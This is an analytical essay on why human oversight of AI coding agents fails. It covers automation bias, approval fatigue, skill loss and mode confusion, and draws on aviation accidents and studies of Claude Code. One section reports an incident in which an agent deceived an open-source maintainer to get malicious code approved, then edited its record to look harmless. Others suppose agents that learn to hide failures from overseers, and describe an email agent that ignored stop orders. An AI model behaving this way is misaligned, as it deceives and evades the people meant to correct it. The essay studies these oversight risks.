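Professional pilots made the same sort of error in simulated flights. Nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire warning, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). The experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

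### What training changes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed this research and concluded that complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Teams show automation bias as well as individuals. The review attributes both problems largely to attention, which fits the finding that complacency appeared when people had other tasks.

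Their conclusion about training is qualified by a second experiment in Skitka's report, in which 144 students flew alone or in pairs. The researchers told some that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. They taught a third group about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. For half the crews, the word "Verify" also appeared with each instruction.

Only the teaching about errors helped. Students who received it followed 43% of the wrong instructions, compared with 64% after ordinary training. None of the measures reduced omissions. Adding a second person made no difference to either kind of error, but the co-pilots had up to 75 multiplication problems to solve, so the experiment compared one busy person with two busy people.

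Commission errors were probably easier to reduce because an instruction prompts a trained person to check, while nothing prompts a check when the automation is silent. An approval request is also a prompt, so teaching programmers about automation bias might improve their answers to requests. It would probably do less to prevent harm that the agent never mentions, such as when Grigorev's agent replaced the state file.

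Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to calling all of this "over-reliance". They argue that the word hides several causes, and that the usual responses, training and new procedures, do not address every one. For example, the student who neglects a gauge because she has to watch the joystick task may still have an accurate opinion of the aid.

### Code that looks fine

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that coding agents give people two things to check, the code they produce and the actions they take along the way. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people check the code.

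Their 36 participants, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the defect made the checks fail, and a comment exposed the problem. Participants could submit their work only after it passed the checks, and the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

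The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was barely higher when they had fixed the defect, so it would have given a manager almost no indication of whether the defect remained.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checks beyond what the task required, but these were often the wrong checks. One task was to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

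Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Performance improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results, but their confidence hardly changed.

A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but a single correct task afterwards may have been enough to undo the effect. When a silent defect came straight after a visible one, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people supplied those 11 cases, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

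It is hard to establish how much of this is automation bias. In the flight experiment, students without an aid faced the same events, which gave the researchers a baseline. *Looks Fine to Me* has no group that reviewed the same code without an agent, and some defects were hard to find, with success ranging from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The missed defects therefore reflect ordinary difficulty as well as any deference to the agent. Difficulty explains the participants' confidence less easily, since people who found a task hard could have rated themselves unsure.

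### Hundreds of requests

Users receive far more requests to approve actions than finished pieces of code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code's default settings required approval for every file write and shell command when Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. Mitchell and colleagues describe the result as approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. In a survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 users of AI agents reported reading the prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

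A prompt may also contain very little to read. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that in most products it is a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and identifies user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains. A user who read that line with full attention could be vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense and still approve a command that harms their files.

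A long run of approvals is therefore hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that such a run may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the work moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

### One dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most approval prompts in Claude Code by default for many subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with data on how people respond to these prompts.

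Users approve 97% of Claude's individual permission requests. That figure proves little on its own, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9%. It is more informative to compare the 3% of permission requests that users reject with the 39% of plans they reject when Claude presents them for approval. Many of the rejected plans may have been a matter of taste rather than danger, but the rejections show that people do push back on some kinds of request.

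Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study that measured how often people catch a dangerous command. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

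Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only six that they refused. The other two numbers in this table follow from the totals.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

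Requiring both approvals would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where a backup was most needed.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. The drop could reflect approval fatigue, but testers who got through 50 prompts before the command appeared may have been quick to approve from the start.

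The setting probably lowered the testers' score. They were working on someone else's code in a temporary environment, where a bad command could not do them any harm. A programmer looking after her own production database would presumably take more care. On the other hand, the testers knew they were in a study, and the command was supposed to be obvious.

A bigger gap is the lack of a false-alarm rate for either the testers or the check. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100% on this test. Auto mode is not that strict, since Gusto, a payroll company that uses it, sees a blocked action in only about 10% of sessions. But without knowing how many safe commands the testers and the check each stop, nobody can say how much better the check is at telling dangerous commands from safe ones.

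Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. At the level of harm that includes deleting rows from a production database, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. However, users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work, and a model graded the harm.

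Anthropic had a commercial reason to want these results. It sells the agent, built the automated check and commissioned the test. It advertises that teams and enterprises using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is very wide. Even if programmers protecting their own systems caught three times the share of dangerous commands that the testers did, they would let through more than half.

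### What waiting for approval gains

At an approval prompt, a coding agent displays a command and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. This is almost literally the robot's waiting move in the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues.

The robot waits because it expects to do better that way, whereas Claude Code's permission system makes the agent wait whether or not it expects to do better. Refusing a prompt also stops only one command, while the switch stops the robot.

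In the earlier worked example, the robot's incentive to defer is 5h − 9.5f. The table takes the hit rate h from the testers' results and sets the false-alarm rate f to 3%, the share of permission requests that ordinary users reject. That share is only a rough stand-in because it comes from different people than the hit rate does. The last column assumes 50 harmful proposals in 1,000.

| Overseer | h | f | Incentive to defer | Harmful actions carried out |
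|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers early in a session | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.565 | 41.5 |
| All testers | 0.136 | 0.03 | 0.395 | 43.2 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.035 | 47.5 |

Waiting for the average tester gains the robot 0.395 per action, about 8% of the 5 it would gain from a perfect overseer. Her approval tells it very little, reducing the chance that the action is harmful from 5% to about 4.5%. A refusal is more informative and raises the chance to 19%. (For comparison, the noisy human of the original analysis refuses at least half of harmful actions at any noise level.)

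After 50 prompts, the robot would do slightly better by acting without her. That result depends on the borrowed 3% false-alarm rate. A tired person who clicks "allow" on almost everything also makes fewer needless refusals, and if her false-alarm rate fell below 2.6%, the robot would again do better by waiting for her, even though she would stop only one harmful action in 20.

Careless approvals can also affect later agents, because developers commonly train models on human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces the effects of poor oversight.

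### A maintainer refuses the code

In a case from July 2026, a person did much better than the testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was running a cyber security evaluation. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious attempt, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and deceived people to win approval for it. The project's human maintainer refused the code. AISI's investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

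This was in some ways a harder test than Anthropic's, because the agent was trying to get the maintainer's approval. The maintainer still refused, which is good evidence that human review of AI-written work has some value.

But the maintainer was not the agent's overseer. The code came from strangers, so no history of good work encouraged complacency. The maintainer had not asked for the code and had no task waiting on it. A programmer approving her own agent's commands has seen it do good work, asked for its help, and needs the result for her own task. These circumstances may explain much of the difference.

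The behaviour began on 25 July, but the people responsible for the agents didn't find out until 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. The institute had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran. The delay was in noticing the behaviour, since staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

One success also doesn't show how often people would catch a problem. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier. It adds that it had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safety filters, and that it does not yet know how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional.

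### When it makes sense not to read

Reading every request is often a poor use of time. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous, that reading takes 20 seconds, and that a reader catches 80% of dangerous commands while someone who clicks through catches 14%. Reading then prevents one more mistake in about 1,500 requests and takes a little over eight hours. Ignoring needless refusals, this is worthwhile only if the average mistake would do more harm than losing that time.

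Careful review isn't worth the effort for a scratch file that the programmer can restore in five minutes, but it clearly is for two and a half years of students' work. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* reasoned in much this way. One said they would check a high-stakes task more closely, but that the study's tasks did not feel serious enough to justify the effort. Anthropic has made automated approval the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

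This selective approach works only if people can recognise a high-stakes request before they decide whether to read it carefully. Grigorev would surely have read more carefully if he had known that "terraform destroy" applied to the course platform. When the prompt shows only a command, the user may have to do most of the checking to find out whether checking is worthwhile.

Someone who has decided not to read approval requests gains little from receiving them. Each click takes time and attention, and it leaves her formally responsible for a decision she did not really make. Turning on automatic approval in a disposable environment is at least more honest, and she can still pay attention to what the agent does. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than newer users but also interrupt the agent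 more often. They may be saving their attention for moments when something looks wrong, although an interruption helps only if it comes before the damage.

The eight-hour estimate also assumes that dangerous requests are accidents that happen at a fixed rate, regardless of who reviews them. That is reasonable for a coding agent that sometimes misunderstands its task, but not for one that can work out which requests people skip and has a reason to exploit this. In the AISI incident, when someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A thousand safe approvals are little evidence that such an agent's next request is safe.

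## How supervising erodes the ability to intervene

The loss of practice that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned about is harder to reverse than inattention. A programmer who has been approving requests without reading them can start reading them again tomorrow.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mostly about industrial process plants, with some examples from cockpits. She starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection with little support for doing them. The operator has to watch the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone who can.

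Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. Fine timing deteriorates without practice, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a novice again. He will also find it hard to tell whether an odd reading is caused by the original fault or by his own clumsy correction.

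An operator who has to intervene also needs to know how the process behaves. People learn this by acting on the process and seeing what happens, and they recall it more easily when they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

Finally, the operator needs to know what the process is doing now and what it is about to do. Bainbridge calls this knowledge "working storage", and it takes time to build. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond to an alarm within seconds can't do that, and probably needs more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

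Asking the operator only to monitor does not avoid the problem. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's work as evidence that people cannot monitor effectively for long. An alarm can replace continuous monitoring, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The designer installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, yet the operator must check those decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", because the operator cannot follow the decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

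A conscientious operator gets as little practice as a careless one, because the automation does the work. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the most investment in training.

Later writers have extended the argument. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticises human-factors engineers for treating variation in human performance as a liability, when training, procedures and automation would seldom work without it. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

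### Stopping is easier than taking over

Pressing an off switch takes much less skill than running a plant by hand. Bainbridge proposes automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Her harder cases are processes that somebody must keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight.

Many coding jobs fall in between. Grigorev's first stop was easy and correct, but it left duplicate resources in place, and he lost the database while cleaning them up. Someone who stops an agent halfway through a job must find out what it has done and how to return to a safe state. Corrigibility also covers modifying the agent, which requires people who can diagnose what went wrong. Lost skill therefore matters least when a stop has no side effects and the need for it is obvious.

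### Out of the loop

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested what happens when automation fails and a person has to take over. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to make or suggest decisions. After the system failed, slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to come next. Awareness varied greatly with how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the lost awareness was the shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving information.

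Participants had only the navigation task to do. Competition for attention, which seems to explain much of complacency, therefore cannot explain this result.

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it took over more stages of a task (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) or did more of the work within a stage. For each experiment, they ranked the systems by degree of automation and by results, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

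| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve results while the automation worked and worsen them after it failed. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying about trees that "the higher they are, the farther they fall". In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the degree of automation had a rank correlation (τ) of −0.84 with both performance after the failure and situation awareness.

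The trade-off was sharper in six experiments where the more automated system chose an action instead of only analysing information. In these experiments, τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure, but the second figure is weakly supported because only two of the six measured performance after a failure. A coding agent is more automated still, since it also runs the commands it chooses.

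These figures show how consistently performance fell but not how far. Most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they believe differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree. The experiments are also better evidence of how people lose track of a system than of how they lose a skill over months of disuse.

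### Air France 447

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit at around 2:02, and two copilots were in charge. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigation authority.

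The captain returned about a minute and a half later. By then the aircraft had stalled, meaning its wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

The failures in the BEA's account correspond closely to the abilities Bainbridge listed. The pilots' control inputs destabilised the flight path. They did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and they never diagnosed the stall, so they did nothing that would have made recovery possible. The captain had even less chance to understand what was happening. He had just under three minutes, while the plant operators Bainbridge described took at least a quarter of an hour to get a feel for a process before taking control of it.

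The accident is a clear example of a sudden handover, but it is weaker evidence that automation had eroded the pilots' skills. It does not show that they could once have handled the situation and had lost the ability through disuse, because faulty airspeed readings might also confuse a pilot who flew by hand every day. The BEA, which does not apportion blame, made 41 recommendations on matters including pilot training, flight simulators and cockpit design.

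### Skill loss after using AI

The best-known field evidence of skill loss after AI use comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. The date determined whether the software was on, so the same doctors kept working both with and without it.

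The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

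AI may not have caused all of this drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see other patients. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced, although that difference was not significant after adjustment. The doctors may have become less attentive in general, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

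The drop was also uneven. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also urged caution about blaming AI alone.

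"Deskilling" may be the wrong word even if AI did cause the drop. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when working without AI. To rule out an unrelated change over time, they also argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in so short a period. The same reasoning makes a change in habits more plausible than a loss of skill.

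A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which requires no laboratory analysis.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
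|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times their odds before it was introduced (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as in Poland, where the odds ratio was 0.69.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Another possible reason for the different findings is that AI had not improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so they may never have come to rely on it. Other direct evidence is scarce. A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found only the Polish study.

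Even a temporary effect would matter for someone overseeing an AI agent, because she usually has to intervene while she is still using AI, as the Polish doctors were, rather than months after giving it up.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer needs to know the subject, judge critically and keep track of what the agent is doing. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents weakens all of these abilities, because people have fewer chances to look for evidence, compare explanations and build up knowledge. Newcomers may never acquire the skills.

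They also describe a potential feedback loop. An overseer who is tired or has lost track of the work approves plans quickly, especially when the agent explains them fluently. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of success, training rewards the agent for confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next overseer then has less reason to think carefully and approves even more readily. This can happen without developers intending it, whenever they train for approval and approval no longer means that somebody has checked the work.

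In another version of the loop, the agent learns which failures people tend to miss. It could then choose its explanations or time its actions to hide a problem. Corrigibility would then have failed as well as human attention, because a corrigible agent does not deceive the people correcting it.

The evidence for the links in this argument varies a great deal.

| Link | Most relevant evidence | Strength |
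|---|---|---|
| People respond worse to failures when automation does more | Experiments combined by Onnasch and colleagues | Direct for other automation, inferred for AI agents |
| Using AI makes people worse at the task without it | Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies | Direct but conflicting |
| People with less skill at a task oversee agents less well | Advanced programmers fixed more silent defects than beginners | Suggestive, from very few people |
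| Overseers get worse as approvals accumulate | Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session | Direct, but compares different people |
| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to oversee | Users prefer and trust models that agree with them | Inferred |

Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who used AI to write essays or answer questions, rather than people who supervised an agent. One example is early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The studies of programmers are more relevant. Experienced developers who oversaw coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are evidence of weak checking, but they don't show that the developers had once checked more carefully.

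"Oversight degrades the overseer" covers two kinds of decline. Fatigue builds up during a session and goes away with rest, while skill erodes over months and takes practice to recover. A programmer could suffer from either without the other. One who reads an agent's code closely every day might maintain her judgement, although she would get less practice at writing code.

The feedback loop also depends on how developers train their models. Mitchell and colleagues note a shift from human feedback towards feedback from AI systems, and say that this makes human feedback a less dependable corrective. The shift should also weaken their loop, because careless human approvals would have less influence on training.

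### A hit rate that depends on the agent

In most of the corrigibility models, the overseer's accuracy does not depend on the agent's track record. Carey and Everitt come closer to allowing for the way supervising erodes the ability to intervene, since they require the agent's policy to keep the human vigilant.

If Bainbridge is right, the hit rate h depends partly on p, the share of the agent's actions that are harmful. As p falls, the overseer gets less practice, and h falls too. An honest and obedient agent could therefore weaken its overseer by doing good work. It could not easily solve this by making more mistakes, because Bainbridge warns that an operator would stop trusting a computer whose failure rate was deliberately raised.

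A more reliable agent also needs fewer corrections, and this is a stronger reply than it may seem. The share of actions that are harmful and get past the overseer is

p(1 − h)

Even if the overseer stops catching anything, a more reliable agent does less harm whenever its failure rate p falls by a larger percentage than the share of harmful actions she used to catch. If p falls by 90%, for example, fewer harmful actions get through unless she used to catch at least 90% of them. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. With overseers like them, a 14% cut in p would more than make up for losing their help altogether.

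This calculation holds the number of actions and the harm per failure constant, but people tend to give a reliable agent more work and wider access. With ten times as many actions, a 90% cut in the failure rate leaves the number of failures unchanged, and any fall in h then makes the outcome worse.

It also assumes that serious failures become rarer at the same rate as routine ones. Suppose a new version of an agent makes a tenth as many routine mistakes but is just as likely to do something catastrophic. The overseer gets less practice, and the share of failures she catches falls from, say, 90% to 50% for both kinds.

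| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Routine failures | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Routine failures missed | 1,000 | 500 |
| Catastrophic failures | 10 | 10 |
| Catastrophic failures missed | 1 | 5 |

The new version would look better in everyday use because half as many routine failures would get through, but so would five times as many catastrophes. Corrigibility researchers have particular reason to worry about this case, because an agent with a subtly wrong goal could become much better at routine work without its goal improving.

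Mitchell and colleagues consider a broader version of the reply, that better alignment will make human oversight unnecessary. They answer that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on human preferences cannot be the whole solution if the people giving feedback are getting worse at judging. That is a good reason to keep oversight for now, but it doesn't settle whether a given improvement in reliability outweighs the resulting loss of skill.

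To settle that, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months as their agents improved, testing the overseers with planted failures at a constant low rate. This would show how quickly h falls and whether the agent's reliability is the cause. They would also need to know whether the agent's own serious failures were becoming rarer, which is much harder to measure. At ten catastrophic failures per million actions, a trial of 100,000 actions would contain one on average, with about a 37% chance of containing none.

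## Not knowing what state the system is in

An attentive, well-practised overseer can still fail if she is wrong about what the system is doing. Mode confusion is a mistake about which mode the system is in. A mode is a setting that changes how a system responds to commands or behaves on its own. Someone who types a password without realizing caps lock is on has made a small mode error.

### Many modes and weak signals

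Much of the research concerns the flight management system, a computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route from takeoff to landing. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) trace mode confusion to gaps in pilots' understanding of this system and to displays that make its state hard to follow.

The system gives pilots at least five modes for changing altitude, and they have to know how each one flies the aircraft and remember which is active. The mode can also change without a command. For example, if a pilot asks for too fast a climb and the airspeed leaves its target range, the system switches modes to protect the aircraft, and the rate of climb may change sharply. The displays show modes as short labels in several places, and pilots have to combine these to work out what the aircraft will do next.

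The same input can also have different effects at different moments. On one airliner, pilots had three ways to enter a descent mode that ignores programmed altitude limits. One was to select a lower altitude when the aircraft was already close to its target altitude. According to Sarter and Woods, a pilot apparently did this without realising it before a crash at Bangalore. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened.

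Unlike a word processor, which does no harm in the wrong mode until somebody types, an autopilot in the wrong mode keeps flying, so a pilot can get into trouble by doing nothing. "Mode awareness" therefore includes anticipating what the system will do as well as knowing its current mode. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, add that a lack of mode awareness also requires a machine whose behaviour is hard to track, so the problem does not lie with the pilot alone.

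### What pilots did not know

Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, asking them to describe times when the automation had surprised them. The 135 who replied gave 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded. Another 38 reports concerned automatic descents, including nine in which the aircraft did not start descending at the planned point. The reports show what kinds of surprise occur but not how often, since pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply.

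The researchers then had 20 pilots fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown with this type of cockpit for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer introduced faults. The pilots also answered questions about what the system was doing or would do next.

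Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The pilots as a group did much worse when the situation was unusual or when they had to predict the system's behaviour.

| Question | Answers from the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| How would you abort the takeoff at 40 knots? | 4 immediately included disconnecting the autothrottle |
| How would you leave the automatic approach mode? | 3 knew all three working methods, and 14 suggested at least one that would fail |
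| Which two mode labels should appear during the takeoff run? | 5 named both |
| When does the mode for abandoning a landing become available? | 5 knew the altitude |

The autothrottle controls engine power. Below 64 knots it drives the engines towards takeoff power, so if a pilot pulls the throttles back without disconnecting the autothrottle, they will move forward again. Sixteen pilots left out that step, and one of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure.

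In another test, the observer cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The main sign was that some symbols disappeared from a display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods did not time the delays precisely, but they concluded that the absence of a symbol may be a poor way to signal a problem.

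Seven pilots, five of them trainees, entered a new target at least once without activating a mode that would bring the aircraft to it. Sarter and Woods contrast this with talking to a human colleague, who would understand that being given a new altitude means flying to it.

The pilots had not learned from experience where the gaps in their knowledge were. After the flight, one said, "I never knew that I did not know this." The routine methods had worked well enough that these gaps seldom mattered.

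The failure rates do not apply to ordinary flights, because the researchers built the scenario around problems they had already found. The study also had no comparison group in an older cockpit, and the question about aborting a takeoff tested only what pilots said they would do. But an AI's off switch is also meant for unusual situations, so poor performance in them is the relevant result.

### A descent near Strasbourg

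On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg with 96 people on board. The crew had planned to approach from one direction, but they accepted an approach from the other to avoid a delay and had little time to prepare for it. The controller's directions also left the aircraft to one side of the expected path, and both pilots concentrated on lining it up with the runway.

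The captain had noted that the approach called for a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. According to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, the autopilot could descend either at a chosen angle or at a chosen vertical speed. Pilots set both with the same knob, read both in the same small window, and switched between the modes with a button. The window showed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3". It showed a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33", leaving off the last two zeros.

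The aircraft began its descent at the right place, but at 3,300 feet per minute instead of about 800. About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain remarked that they needed to watch it. The aircraft hit a mountainside at 2,620 feet, having descended from 5,000 feet in about 45 seconds, and 87 people died. At the intended rate, the same descent would have taken about three minutes.

France's Commission of Investigation, in *Direct Causes of the Accident*, could not establish with certainty why the rate was so high. It thought it "quite probable" that the crew had either misunderstood which mode was active or set the wrong value, and "very improbable" that the control unit was faulty. The mix-up between angle and speed is therefore the leading explanation, but it has not been proven.

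Whatever the cause, the crew did not notice that they were descending four times too fast, with the nose unusually low and the speed increasing. The Commission of Investigation attributed this to factors including poor communication between the pilots, few cross-checks, a sudden increase in workload and the design of the displays. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, which would have given the crew a last chance to notice. Air Inter had decided against fitting one after trials in the 1970s produced many false alarms. The systems had since improved, and the airline was buying them but had not yet installed them on its A320s.

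The display showed the active mode next to the number throughout. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* criticises small labels that a pilot has to look at directly and decode. It cannot rule out similar lapses in cross-checking "whatever the level of training may be", and recommends a display in unambiguous units. The manufacturer later changed the display so that the same setting appears as "-3300".

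In this leading explanation, the pilots misunderstood a choice they had made, whereas on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* the system changed modes by itself. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda in June 1995, the cable to its satellite navigation antenna came apart, according to the NTSB. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading, and the autopilot stopped correcting for wind and current. The ship ran aground off Massachusetts some 34 hours after departure, according to a timeline by the German research group RVS (2003), about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody died.

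The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) lists the officers' overreliance on automation, their training and the design of the equipment among the causes. When the receiver changed mode, it sounded an alarm for one second and showed a tiny "DR", but it was in a room behind the officers' console, and they did not notice the change. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot did not register this because its manufacturer had not programmed it to check for that mark.

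### Asking, acting or delegating

In the off-switch game, the human always knows whether the robot is waiting for her, because she gets a turn only if it waits. People who use AI agents have to work out whether an agent is waiting for approval, carrying out a task by itself, or passing parts of the task to sub-agents that it starts.

Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose email agent ignored her orders to stop, had believed it would wait for her approval. She explained in posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that her instruction to wait had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger context compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

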